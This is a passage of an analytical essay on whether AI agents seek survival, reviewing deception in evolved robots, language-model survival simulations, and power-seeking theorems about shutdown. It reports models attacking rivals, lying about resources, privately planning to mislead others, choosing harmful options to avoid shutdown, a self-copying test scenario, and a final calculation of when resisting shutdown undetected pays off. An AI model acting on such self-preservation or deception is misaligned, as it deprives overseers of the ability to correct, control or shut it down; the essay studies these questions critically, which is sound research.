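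The hider comes much closer to belief-based deception than the evolved robots do, because it represents what the seeker will conclude and chooses its signal on that basis. Wagner and Arkin note that the Lausanne robots managed with "little or no actual planning". But the programmers supplied the hider's model, its set of false signals and the rule for when to use them, so its behaviour isn't evidence that deception tends to arise by itself.

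The hider could also adapt if it learned that its opponent was deaf, by switching from sound to tracks. An evolved robot would keep using its light the same way even if every other robot became blind to it, and only its descendants could change. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on using artificial agents to study behaviour, draws a similar lesson from the Lausanne experiment. Since very simple systems can produce functionally deceptive behaviour, it recommends comparing animals or machines by how complex their deception is, or how well it carries over to new contexts, rather than by whether they deceive at all.

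The conditions that Wagner and Arkin wrote into their program resemble those under which the Lausanne robots evolved to hide food. Unrelated robots that competed as individuals had conflicting interests, and each depended on what the others did because crowding lowered their scores. When the robots were clones, or when the computer copied whole colonies, much of the conflict disappeared and their lights became helpful.

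### Signalling between agents that learn

Researchers have also studied honesty in agents that learn by trial and error. *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) used the Sir Philip Sidney game, which biologist John Maynard Smith devised to show how honest signals could evolve. One player has water. The other may be thirsty, and can ask for the water by sending a signal that reduces its own reward. The first player sees the signal but cannot tell whether the other is thirsty, and decides whether to give the water away. A dishonest player would ask without being thirsty.

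Each player's payoff is its own chance of survival plus r times the other's, where r is their relatedness. A donor survives for certain if it keeps the water and with probability U if it gives the water away. A thirsty partner dies without water and survives with it. If the partner is thirsty and no signal is sent, the donor therefore gets 1 for keeping the water and U + r for giving it, so it should give whenever U + r exceeds 1. For example, if U is 0.8 and r is 0.5, the donor gets 1.3 for giving.

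In that case, the donor does better by giving the water anyway, so a partner that is always thirsty has no reason to ask, and signalling would only reduce its reward. Most of the learning agents settled on this outcome, with one staying silent and the other giving regardless. When giving wasn't worthwhile, the partner learned to stay silent and the donor learned to keep the water. Agents benefited from neither honest nor dishonest signals, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling.

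That conclusion seems too broad. The results are for a partner that is always thirsty and for one that never is. In both cases, the donor can learn what its partner needs without a signal, so the partner has nothing to be honest or dishonest about.

The same payoffs can reward lying if thirst varies. Suppose U and r are as before, a partner that isn't thirsty survives without water with probability 0.8, and asking lowers the partner's payoff by 0.05. A donor that knew its partner's state would give water only to a thirsty one. If the donor trusted the signal instead, a partner that wasn't thirsty would get 1.35 by asking and 1.30 by staying silent. An agent trained on a mixture of the two states could therefore gain by lying, at least until donors stopped trusting the signal.

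## Do language models seek survival in artificial-life worlds?

Unlike the players in the Sir Philip Sidney game, which started without habits and learned only from the game's payoffs, a language model enters a simulated world with many habits. Its developers have trained it to predict huge amounts of text, most of it written by people, and then to be a useful assistant. The simulation doesn't change the model's connections, and when an agent dies, the same model usually goes on controlling others, so the death can't shape the model.

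A language model's behavior in these worlds is a different kind of evidence from foraging by creatures that evolved from random networks. If a language model gathers energy or kills a rival, the cause must lie in its earlier training or in the prompt, the text that describes its situation. Unlike the evolved controllers, though, language models can reason in words about what an action will lead to. Their behavior is therefore evidence about what a system that plans would do, which is the half of instrumental convergence that evolved robots barely test.

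### A grid with sharing and killing

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The rules were as follows:

- Moving costs 2 units of energy, and staying put costs 1.
- An agent gains 50 units by stepping onto an energy source.
- Reproducing costs 150 units.
- An agent can give energy to a neighbour, or kill it and take its energy.
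- An agent that runs out of energy dies.

At each step, the model received its agent's energy level and age, the positions of nearby objects, any messages, and its own notes from the last three steps. It then wrote a summary, its "thoughts and feelings", and its next action.

The prompt contained no instruction to survive and, in most of the experiments, no other goal. But it wasn't neutral, because it stated that agents die without energy and described the option to "attack and kill" others as a way to get their energy. In preliminary runs, Masumori and Ikegami replaced this phrase with "attack" or "attack and eliminate" and saw similar behaviour.

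Single agents gathered energy without being told to, and collected two to three times as much when they received coordinates instead of a map made of text characters. GPT-4o-mini agents also reproduced, most of them soon after they had enough energy. In populations of up to 60, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents sometimes killed others, while GPT-4.1-mini agents concentrated on reproducing.

Two further experiments tested survival more directly. In one, two neighbouring agents had 20 units of energy each and the grid contained none. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, so killing the other one early could roughly double its life. In the other, Masumori and Ikegami told a single agent to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. In some runs the agent had a safe path, while in others it had to cross poison and they warned it in the prompt that it would "die soon" if it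 stepped there.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
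| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but they almost certainly ran six per condition. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations are also consistent with six trials. For example, GPT-4.1-mini agents in the game version shared an average of 2.83 times, with a standard deviation of 6.94. One trial with 17 shares and five with none would give those figures.

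GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and each Gemini model attacked in three. These results show that some models will kill another agent in this situation without being instructed to, but there were too few trials to rank the models with much confidence.

Combining results across models gives stronger evidence that the poison reduced compliance. Together, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in all 18 safe trials but in only six of 18 trials with poison, a drop too large to attribute to chance. GPT-4o-mini adds little evidence because it complied in only half of its safe trials.

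"Complied" probably means the agent walked into the poison, not that it reached the treasure. Even the three models that always complied moved an average of only 6.7 cells north in the poison trials, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they seem to have died before reaching the treasure.

Turning back kept the agent alive but guaranteed that it would fail its task, while going on gave it at least some chance of success, as far as it knew. An agent that cared only about the treasure would have had nothing to lose by trying, so the refusals aren't examples of survival as a means to the assigned goal.

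### Is "survival instinct" the right name?

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some of the models have "genuine survival instincts". The refusals are their best evidence, since those agents gave up a task to stay alive. But GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time.

They also write that all the models made survival-oriented decisions, whether by protecting themselves, producing offspring or helping the group. It is hard to see what could count against a claim this broad. GPT-4o agents that killed their neighbour and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents that gave energy away would both support it. Their claim that larger models are more aggressive doesn't fit the table well, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

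The game version differed from the original only by the added sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", which reduced the number of trials in which GPT-4o attacked from five to one. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that GPT-4o wasn't merely playing a game in the original version. Their argument has some force, because a model that already took the scenario for a game should have behaved much the same when told it was one. But GPT-4o could equally have treated the first prompt as a grim story about survival and the second as something lighter.

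The drop itself is also uncertain. If the sentence made no difference, randomly splitting the same 12 results into two groups would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from three attacks to none, although the paper's text describes the change in the opposite direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in three trials with the sentence and three without it.

Floreano and Mondada tested their robot with a full battery as well as a nearly empty one. Masumori and Ikegami report the two-agent test only at 20 units. Without the same test at, say, 300 units, we can't tell how much the attacks depended on need.

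Masumori (2026) concludes more cautiously in *OpenLife* that a disposition towards self-maintenance may "already be latent". He also writes that agents put self-preservation, including attacks on competitors, ahead of assigned tasks. This seems to merge the two experiments, because the agents that attacked had no assigned task.

### Imitation, guesswork or reasoning

Masumori and Ikegami think the behaviour comes from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. A model that has learned to continue such text could produce a desperate character's decisions without any stake in the outcome. People in stories also share their last food, so imitation could explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour as well.

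A model might instead infer how it is expected to act. A prompt that mentions death, low energy and killing for energy is a fairly strong hint about what the experimenter is interested in. This differs from imitation because the model would be responding to the apparent purpose of the exercise.

The explanation closest to Omohundro's is that the model reasons from a goal to the need to survive. Before attacking, one agent wrote that this "may be the only way to survive", which sounds like such reasoning. But the agent had been prompted for its thoughts and feelings, and a model imitating a starving person would probably write much the same. The two-agent test also gave the agents no goal that surviving would help them achieve, so the model would have had to supply one.

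Changing the two-agent test could help distinguish between these explanations. The predictions below are rough, and more than one explanation could be true of the same model. For instance, it could be imitating a person who reasons from a goal.

| Change | Imitation | Guessing the purpose | Reasoning from a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rules but remove words such as "die" and "kill" | Fewer attacks | Probably fewer attacks | No change |
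| Say that the study is about cooperation | Little change | Fewer attacks | No change |
| Add a task that the other agent would finish equally well | Little change | Unclear | Few or no attacks |

The preliminary runs with "attack" in place of "attack and kill" were a small step towards the first of these, but the prompt still told agents that they could die.

A study outside artificial life illustrates how hard it is to rule out role-play. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 scenarios that offered a choice between behaving ethically and avoiding a threat such as shutdown. They told each model to write one set of thoughts for users and another that nobody else would see, and to make a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its hidden ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose in about two-thirds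 of cases and almost never picked the harmful option in the rest. Asking for secret thoughts invites a model to write a character with something to hide, so the gap in GPT-5-Chat's answers may be partly due to the request.

Lu and colleagues also looked inside models for a pattern of activity associated with self-preservation. This activity was stronger when the models made harmful choices, and adjusting it changed how often they made them. That is evidence of something like a trait inside the model, but it doesn't rule out imitation, because a model would also need to represent self-preservation internally to portray a character who tries to preserve itself.

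### Did the pattern hold in 2026?

Newer models have replaced all eight that Masumori and Ikegami tested. None of the following simulations repeats their two-agent test, but each puts language models in a world where they can run out of energy.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Agents had to spend credits to recharge. They earned credits when other agents voted for their work, and they could also steal them. In this study, the prompt listed living first among the agents' ultimate goals and included a warning in capital letters that they would die at zero energy.

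Agents could also die if the others voted to remove them. The table shows the deaths and false pleas that Akkil and colleagues counted, along with crime figures from their paper and two news reports (Euronews, 2026; Fortune, 2026).

| Model running the agents | Alive after 15 days | Assaults, thefts and arsons | Confirmed false pleas of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
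| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 237 | 7 |

The GPT-5-mini agents all died within seven days because, according to Euronews, they didn't take the actions they needed to survive. This counts against the idea that all language models have a survival instinct, since these agents had explicit instructions to live. But they may have tried to survive and lacked the skill, which their deaths alone can't rule out. The town had more than 120 tools, many of which worked only in particular places.

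The crimes are also poor evidence that the agents were trying to survive. The prompt listed punching as one way to gain influence, though it also described violence as criminal. One agent's role description told it to take what it could.

The false pleas are more relevant because they were lies told to get resources. Agents told others they had no credits and would shut down, while the town's records showed they still had some. One Grok agent claimed to be dying while it held about 15 credits. The counts exaggerate how often this happened, because the same plea to five neighbours counted five times. The table also covers only one run of each town, though Akkil and colleagues report that repeat runs had broadly similar outcomes. They chose cheaper models over each company's best.

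*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to the original experiment. Its agents, powered by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, live on a grid for at most 100 steps and can give energy, take it or use it to reproduce. In one condition, the prompt contained only the physical rules. Populations still lasted about 1,590 steps on average, nearly 16 full lifetimes, so the agents must have been feeding and reproducing without being told to do either.

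However, aggression was rare and sharing was common. Attacks and fights over territory were more frequent when food was plentiful than in the standard version, where it was scarce. If desperation caused the violence, one would expect the opposite, though the agents with plenty of food also had longer memories, which could have contributed. *TerraLingua* attributes the general friendliness to training on human ratings. If that is right, later training can matter as much as the survival stories in a model's original data.

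One agent in that world wrote a public notice warning that food was sparse in the south. In its private reasoning, it said its aim was "to mislead others into thinking the south is sparse" and so keep its own path clear. It described the false belief it wanted to create and how it would benefit, whereas the Lausanne robots hid food by keeping their lights off, without representing what other robots would conclude.

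When the prompt encouraged creativity, populations produced more written objects per agent than in any other condition, but the agents neglected food and hardly reproduced. These populations lasted only about 108 steps, little more than one lifetime. More food could have given an agent longer to create things, so if instrumental convergence held, the agents should have foraged more. The same reasoning does not apply to reproduction, which would have used an agent's energy without helping it create anything itself.

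In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) tested two different goals in the same world. Five small models, with between 4 and 9 billion parameters, spent energy on every word they produced and earned it by answering exam questions. They shut down when their energy reached zero, but a donation from another agent could restart them. All of them were instructed to stay active. In one version they also had to maximise their own energy, and in the other they had to maximise the group's total.

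Agents that had to maximise their own energy never donated any in the standard set-up. With the group goal, the model Gemma4-E4B spent 29% of its turns donating, mostly to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy. It shut down in two of its five runs with this goal, but never when maximising its own energy. Only one model used the option to sabotage other agents' work, four times in all, and only when maximising its own energy.

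This is the best evidence among these simulations that a language model's goal affects how it treats its own survival. The models didn't pursue the group goal very well, though. The two that received most of the donations gained less than half a unit of energy for each unit they used, so reviving them probably lowered the total. A donor that gave away its last energy also lost less than it would have by dying, because another agent could restart it. When Hansen and colleagues made every model use the same amount of energy per word, no agent shut down and none donated, whichever goal it had.

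## When does having a goal make survival worth seeking?

In the simulation by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, changing the models' goal changed how much energy one of them gave away, and therefore how often it shut down. This is consistent with instrumental convergence, which covers a wide range of goals but not every goal. To test the thesis, we need to know which goals make survival worth what the agent gives up for it, and how common those goals are.

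### The arguments step by step

Omohundro later reduced his argument about the chess robot to one sentence, and he says his nine-year-old nephew can easily explain its logic to friends. In *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the robot a more exact goal, and the argument is then roughly as follows.

1. The robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players.
2. Once somebody unplugs it, it will win no more games.
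3. It does whatever it expects to serve its goal best.
4. So it will try to stop people from unplugging it.

The conclusion depends on two more premises. The robot must be able to guard its plug, and guarding it must save more wins than it loses. A robot that had to forfeit a whole tournament to guard its plug for one afternoon might win more by leaving the plug unguarded.

Omohundro calls the result a drive, but Bostrom finds the word misleading. He points out that filling in a tax return helps people with many of their goals, yet nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to do it.

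1. For a wide range of final goals that extend into the future, an agent could often do more for its goal later if it were still around.
2. So agents with such goals often have an instrumental reason to survive.
3. More intelligent agents are more likely to recognise such reasons and act on them.
4. So many intelligent agents are likely to try to survive.

Critics mostly attack the move to the last step. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that survival may help with one of an agent's goals, but we can't conclude that the agent will pursue survival unless we know what else it wants and how much. Thorstad made the same point about money.

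Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means making the goal more likely, for example, we have to say which alternative we are comparing with. Guarding the plug makes the robot more likely to win than if somebody pulled the plug, but perhaps less likely than if it had spent the time practising.

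### Counting reward functions

"A wide range of final goals" is too vague to test. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced it with something they could count. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, which has these parts:

- a finite set of states, such as the positions in a game
- a set of actions, each leading to a next state that depends only on the present state and the action, and possibly on chance
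- a reward function, which gives each state a number
- a discount rate between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

A policy picks an action for every state. It is optimal if no other policy yields more total discounted reward. In this model the reward function is the agent's final goal, so one can keep the world the same, change the reward function and see whether the optimal policy changes.

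Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose any of three other final states. It remains in its final state forever, and only the reward there matters. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, we can draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state then has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4.

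Turner and colleagues reach their general result without assuming independent rewards. Suppose the rewards are 10, 3, 2 and 1, which can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. In six of these, shutdown gets the 10 and the agent should shut down. In the other 18, it should stay on. The same count holds for any four different numbers, because swapping shutdown's reward with that of any other state turns an assignment that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on.

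Their proof relies on this symmetry. Suppose one action leads to a set of options that includes a copy of another action's options, with the states relabelled. Then the larger set is optimal for at least half of the ways of rearranging any reward function, which is what they mean by "most" reward functions.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

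Here s is the agent's present state, γ is the discount rate, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s. The average is over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If the rewards in the small world are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. An agent that has stayed on and can still choose has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards.

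Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules but dropping the usual score. In one position, the player dies at once by going left, but can reach thousands of lasting outcomes by going another way. A player that maximises its average reward over unlimited time therefore shouldn't go left for most reward functions, including ones that have nothing to do with eating dots.

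### Changing the example

The figure of 3/4 depends on several assumptions, and changing any one of them can remove the advantage of staying on. The rewards in the table below are again spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Change to the small world | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Avoiding shutdown costs 0.25 | 50% |
| Avoiding shutdown costs 0.5 | 27% |
| Chance picks among the three states, not the agent | 50% |
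| Shutdown also lets the agent choose among three states | 50% |
| Shutdown lets the agent choose among nine states | 25% |
| A designer sets the reward for shutdown at 1 | 0% |

If avoiding shutdown reduces the agent's reward by c, the chance that it is still the better choice is 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. A bonus for shutting down has the same effect as a penalty of the same size for avoiding it. A penalty equal to a quarter of the range of rewards therefore makes the odds about even, although the agent has three times as many options if it stays on.

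The rows with several shutdown states are a version of an objection from Thorstad. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the symmetry argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could then make an agent safe just by telling it about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. The natural reply, that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same and value them alike, relies on an assumption about what the agent values rather than on counting states.

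The same difficulty arises in a milder form in Pac-Man. Turner and colleagues treat "game over" as a state that shows the final position on the screen, so there is a separate "game over" state for each position in which the player can die. They compare the single "game over" state that follows from going left with all the other states the player could reach. For a robot, running out of power in one corner and running out in another could likewise count as two outcomes or as one.

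### Does a random agent prefer to live?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also assumes we know nothing about an agent's desires and draws them at random, but he is much less impressed by the result. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. If an agent only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

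He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. This is the case in the table where chance picks the final state, so it doesn't contradict the 3/4 result. Staying on has an advantage in the small world only because the agent gets to choose again afterwards.

Gallow accepts that advantage. In one of his examples, an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. With four prizes and random desires, the agent prefers today's only a quarter of the time, so it will usually wait. He concludes that agents with random desires are biased towards acts that allow more choices later, but denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival.

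He separates the two by describing an agent that can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its complete plans begin with playing, so an agent equally likely to favour any plan will probably pull the trigger. The example shows that keeping options open is different from staying alive, but it is less useful as a guide to ordinary cases because it works only if the safe option is a life with no further choices.

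When there are three or more options, Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. This bias could count against survival. He remarks that if an agent is highly novel and disruptive, protecting its life may leave more to chance than ending it.

Tarsney makes the best case that an agent would seek survival under these assumptions. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Death leaves only one lottery, because a dead agent can't influence anything. By surviving, the agent could still get roughly that lottery if it did nothing, and could get others by acting. Survival therefore adds options without removing any, and he proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If survival would let the agent improve on the lottery it gets by dying,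 whatever its goals were, it will almost certainly choose to survive and will accept some small risk or sacrifice to do so.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree mainly about whether being alive and idle counts as the same outcome as being dead. Tarsney treats them as the same, and calls this an idealisation. Gallow lets his agent care about the difference. An agent that would rather be off than idle loses something by staying on, so for that agent survival doesn't simply add options. Tarsney's assumption is reasonable for a goal like winning chess games, which doesn't depend on what the robot does between games, but it would be wrong for a robot whose designers had rewarded it for being off.

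Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving each of the rest at 1/6.

| Agent's goal | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it favours one |
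|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good, one is bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is good, three are bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the worst case, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the kind of agent. Tarsney thinks this matters less for an agent with a real chance of nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive under almost any goal. No robot or program in the experiments covered so far had such a chance.

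### One agent and its possible goals

Thorstad's deepest objection is that counting possible goals doesn't determine what an agent with a particular goal should do. If a designer gives shutdown a reward of 10 and the other three states rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the agent should shut down, even though 18 of the 24 ways to assign those rewards favour staying on.

Thorstad doubts that the designer was just lucky and that a slightly different training process might have produced one of those 18. He uses his own values as an example, putting helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values is mathematically possible, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have ended up with them that way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would multiply the rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

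Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say we should only expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power when we have no other information. We usually have some, because designers try to choose good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems address only resistance to shutdown, which falls far short of disempowering humanity. He has argued against the theorems since at least *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024). This objection matters for his subject, catastrophic risk, but much less here, where the behaviour in question is shutdown avoidance.

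*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on random goals. It argues from premises about persistence that the human ability to override an agent is a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, so Gallow's doubts about how to distribute probability over goals don't apply. But the argument gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size, and the paper acknowledges that it "yields an incentive, not a prediction". The size matters because drawbacks like those in the table can outweigh an agent's reason to avoid shutdown.

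### Optimal agents and trained ones

All of this concerns agents that choose optimally. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their theorems cover only finite worlds whose full state the agent can observe.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their result depends instead on whether changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect a decision-maker towards different outcomes. In the small world, an agent that always chose the second-best final state would be a poor optimiser, but it would still stay on in 18 of the 24 arrangements, because shutdown has the second-highest reward in only six. An agent that always chose the worst state would also stay on in 18.

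Evolutionary algorithms satisfy this requirement only in part. An experimenter can change the fitness function, but the population may not evolve the behavior that the new function rewards. The evolved Seaquest players kept running out of oxygen, although surfacing would have given them more time to score, and the robots in Lausanne mostly failed to recharge once there were obstacles. In the small world, this would be as if one or more of the three other states were optimal but the search couldn't reach them. A search that can't find most of the outcomes available to a survivor has no particular tendency to produce survivors.

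The theorems also describe a collection of agents, not any particular one. In a forum discussion of this work, one participant argues that agents selected from the collection in the way the theorems describe will seek power, but that this is weaker than showing that a particular agent is likely to. Elstner agrees about Turner's own work, but thinks that later work by Victoria Krakovna, which extends the theorems towards trained agents, comes closer to the stronger claim.

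A designer can reward a robot for working for an hour and then switching itself off. Most other reward functions would favour different behaviour, but that doesn't make training the robot to do this any harder.

### When survival pays

For an agent whose goal we do know, there is no need to count goals. We can ask directly whether protecting itself would raise its score. It will, on average, if

p × (A − D) > C

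where

- p is how much the protective behaviour raises the chance of survival,
- A is the score still to come if the agent survives,
- D is the score still to come if it doesn't, including anything that others would add, and
- C is the score it gives up to protect itself.

A goal therefore makes survival worth seeking only when four conditions hold. First, there must be points still to earn that depend on the agent's survival, which is usually true when a score accumulates over time. Second, death must be possible within the scored period. Third, the agent must be able to make death less likely. If either the second or third condition fails, p is zero. Fourth, what the agent gives up to protect itself must be worth less than the expected gain.

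The imaginary sweeping robot illustrates all four. Suppose it collects half a gram of dust per minute, has 20% of its charge left, and has six hours to go. If it keeps sweeping, it will collect 12 g in 24 minutes and then stop for good. If it goes to the dock, it will spend 12 minutes getting there and 54 charging. With a second trip to recharge, it can sweep for 216 minutes in total and collect 108 g. However, a box may be blocking the dock for the rest of the day, in which case the robot will run out of power beside it and collect nothing more.

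Here A is 108, D is 0 and C is 12, so going to the dock is worthwhile if the chance that it is clear is greater than one in nine. Changing the conditions one at a time gives different answers.

| Change | What happens to the sum | Does the trip pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Only 30 minutes remain | At most 18 minutes are left for sweeping after the trip, so A is at most 9 | No |
| The robot runs on mains power | It can't run out, so p is 0 | No |
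| The dock is certainly blocked | p is 0 | No |
| A replacement would collect 100 g after the robot stops | D rises to 100, so A − D is only 8 | No |

The replacement changes whether survival is worth seeking, even though the goal, the battery and the dock stay the same. The total is 112 g if the first robot works until it stops, and at most 108 g if it saves itself. The scoring method can have the same effect. For example, dividing the recharging robot's score by the number of steps it lived would have changed whether survival was worth seeking.

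The theorems leave p and C out of the inequality. In the small world, A is the best of the three rewards available to an agent that stays on, and D is the reward for shutdown. Turner and colleagues count the reward functions for which A is greater than D. In effect, they assume that the agent is certain to survive and gives up nothing to do so, which makes p equal to 1 and C equal to 0. Most real cases of self-preservation also depend on p and C.

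Even when all four conditions hold, a planner has to detect that survival helps achieve the goal, or an evolutionary algorithm has to find a controller that takes advantage of this.

### Many goals in one world

The theorems cover many goals in a fixed world, while most experiments in evolutionary robotics and artificial life use one goal, sometimes in several worlds. Floreano and Mondada's robot met all four conditions, but under only one fitness function.

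Some studies have compared two goals, including one by Hansen and colleagues on language models. Yaeger came close to such a comparison when he scored his PolyWorld creatures on the complexity of their network activity, and they neglected their food. Turner and colleagues cite research on Atari games in which avoiding death helped agents both finish the game and satisfy their curiosity, which is a quite different goal. This is evidence of convergence, but two goals are too few to show that most goals make survival worth seeking.

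*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. The paper is partly a response to Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who argued in 2025 that apparent self-preservation in language models might result from conflicting instructions. A better measure could help to show whether a model favours its own survival, but it wouldn't show how many different goals would lead a model to do so.

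A direct test would put the same robot in the same arena, evolve a separate population under each of, say, 40 fitness functions, and count how many populations learn to recharge. If the small world were a fair model of the arena, about 30 should. The experimenters would also need to work out in advance, perhaps with a hand-written controller, whether recharging raises the score under each function. Otherwise a low count could mean either that recharging seldom raises the score or that it seldom evolves even when it would.

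The result would depend heavily on how the experimenters chose the 40 functions. If each function rewarded the total time spent in some part of the floor with the motors running, recharging would nearly always raise the score. If each rewarded only the robot's final position, recharging would rarely help in an arena as small as the one in Lausanne, because a robot could reach the right spot on its first battery and stay there after the power ran out. Since two sets of 40 different goals could give such different results, a count of goals means little unless the experimenters can also explain why an agent is likely to have those goals rather than others.

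## Would AI systems have to evolve before they sought survival?

Counting the goals an agent could have doesn't show which ones it will have. Evolution determines which goals animals have, and some researchers think only evolution makes a creature try to stay alive. If they are right, AI systems that never evolved have no drive to survive.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but doesn't supply the goal. In animals, natural selection built in the goals of survival and reproduction, and intelligence evolved because it served them. AI systems haven't been through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They add that even in animals, intelligence and dominance don't always go together.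 Orangutans are among the cleverest animals, but they mostly live alone and the females don't seek dominance.

This is a good argument against expecting a clever machine to want survival or power for its own sake. It fits the simulated prey well, whose fears and appetites existed only because they had helped the prey's ancestors. But it doesn't rule out survival as an instrumental goal. Omohundro's chess robot never evolved and places no value on its own existence, but it still has a reason to avoid being unplugged, because it can't win games once it is.

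Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives the same reply in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). When the reporter asked him whether the language model Claude has a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it needs to survive. He had been describing a test in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then showed it an email explaining that the company was about to shut it down and how it might copy itself to another server. The test gave the chatbot a goal that shutdown would defeat, as Omohundro's argument requires, but it also set up a story in which copying itself was the obvious next step.

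### Do programmed goals count as goals?

In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026) thinks the answer depends on what "goal" means, because evolved creatures and programs have different kinds of goals. An animal carries its goals into every situation and resists attempts to override them. A chess program's goal covers one game, or even one move, and no chess program resists being switched off when it is about to deliver checkmate.

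Boudry argues that designers should give AI systems goals that are conditional and limited in time, such as doing a task only while running and always accepting new instructions. They could add a rule that reduces the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way.

The chess program is a poor counterexample because the thesis doesn't predict that such a program would resist being switched off. The program represents only the board, so it can't foresee a shutdown, and it couldn't prevent one if it did. A fair test needs a system that can foresee a shutdown, can prevent it, and would lose something if it happened.

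Limiting the goal in time doesn't remove the problem either, because a robot that has to deliver coffee by noon has a reason to keep running until noon. Boudry's other condition, that the goal applies only while the system is running, would remove that reason. But Omohundro expected self-protection "unless explicitly counteracted", and a rule of this kind counteracts it, so the rule isn't evidence that the tendency doesn't exist.

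The best answer to Boudry is that developers can't simply write such a rule into a trained system. They reward behaviour, and the system may learn something other than what they intended. The penalty for resistance, for example, applies only when somebody detects it. Suppose a system would end with 50 points if it accepted shutdown, 150 if it resisted undetected, and none if it was caught. Resisting would then give it a higher average score than accepting shutdown if the chance of being caught was below two-thirds.

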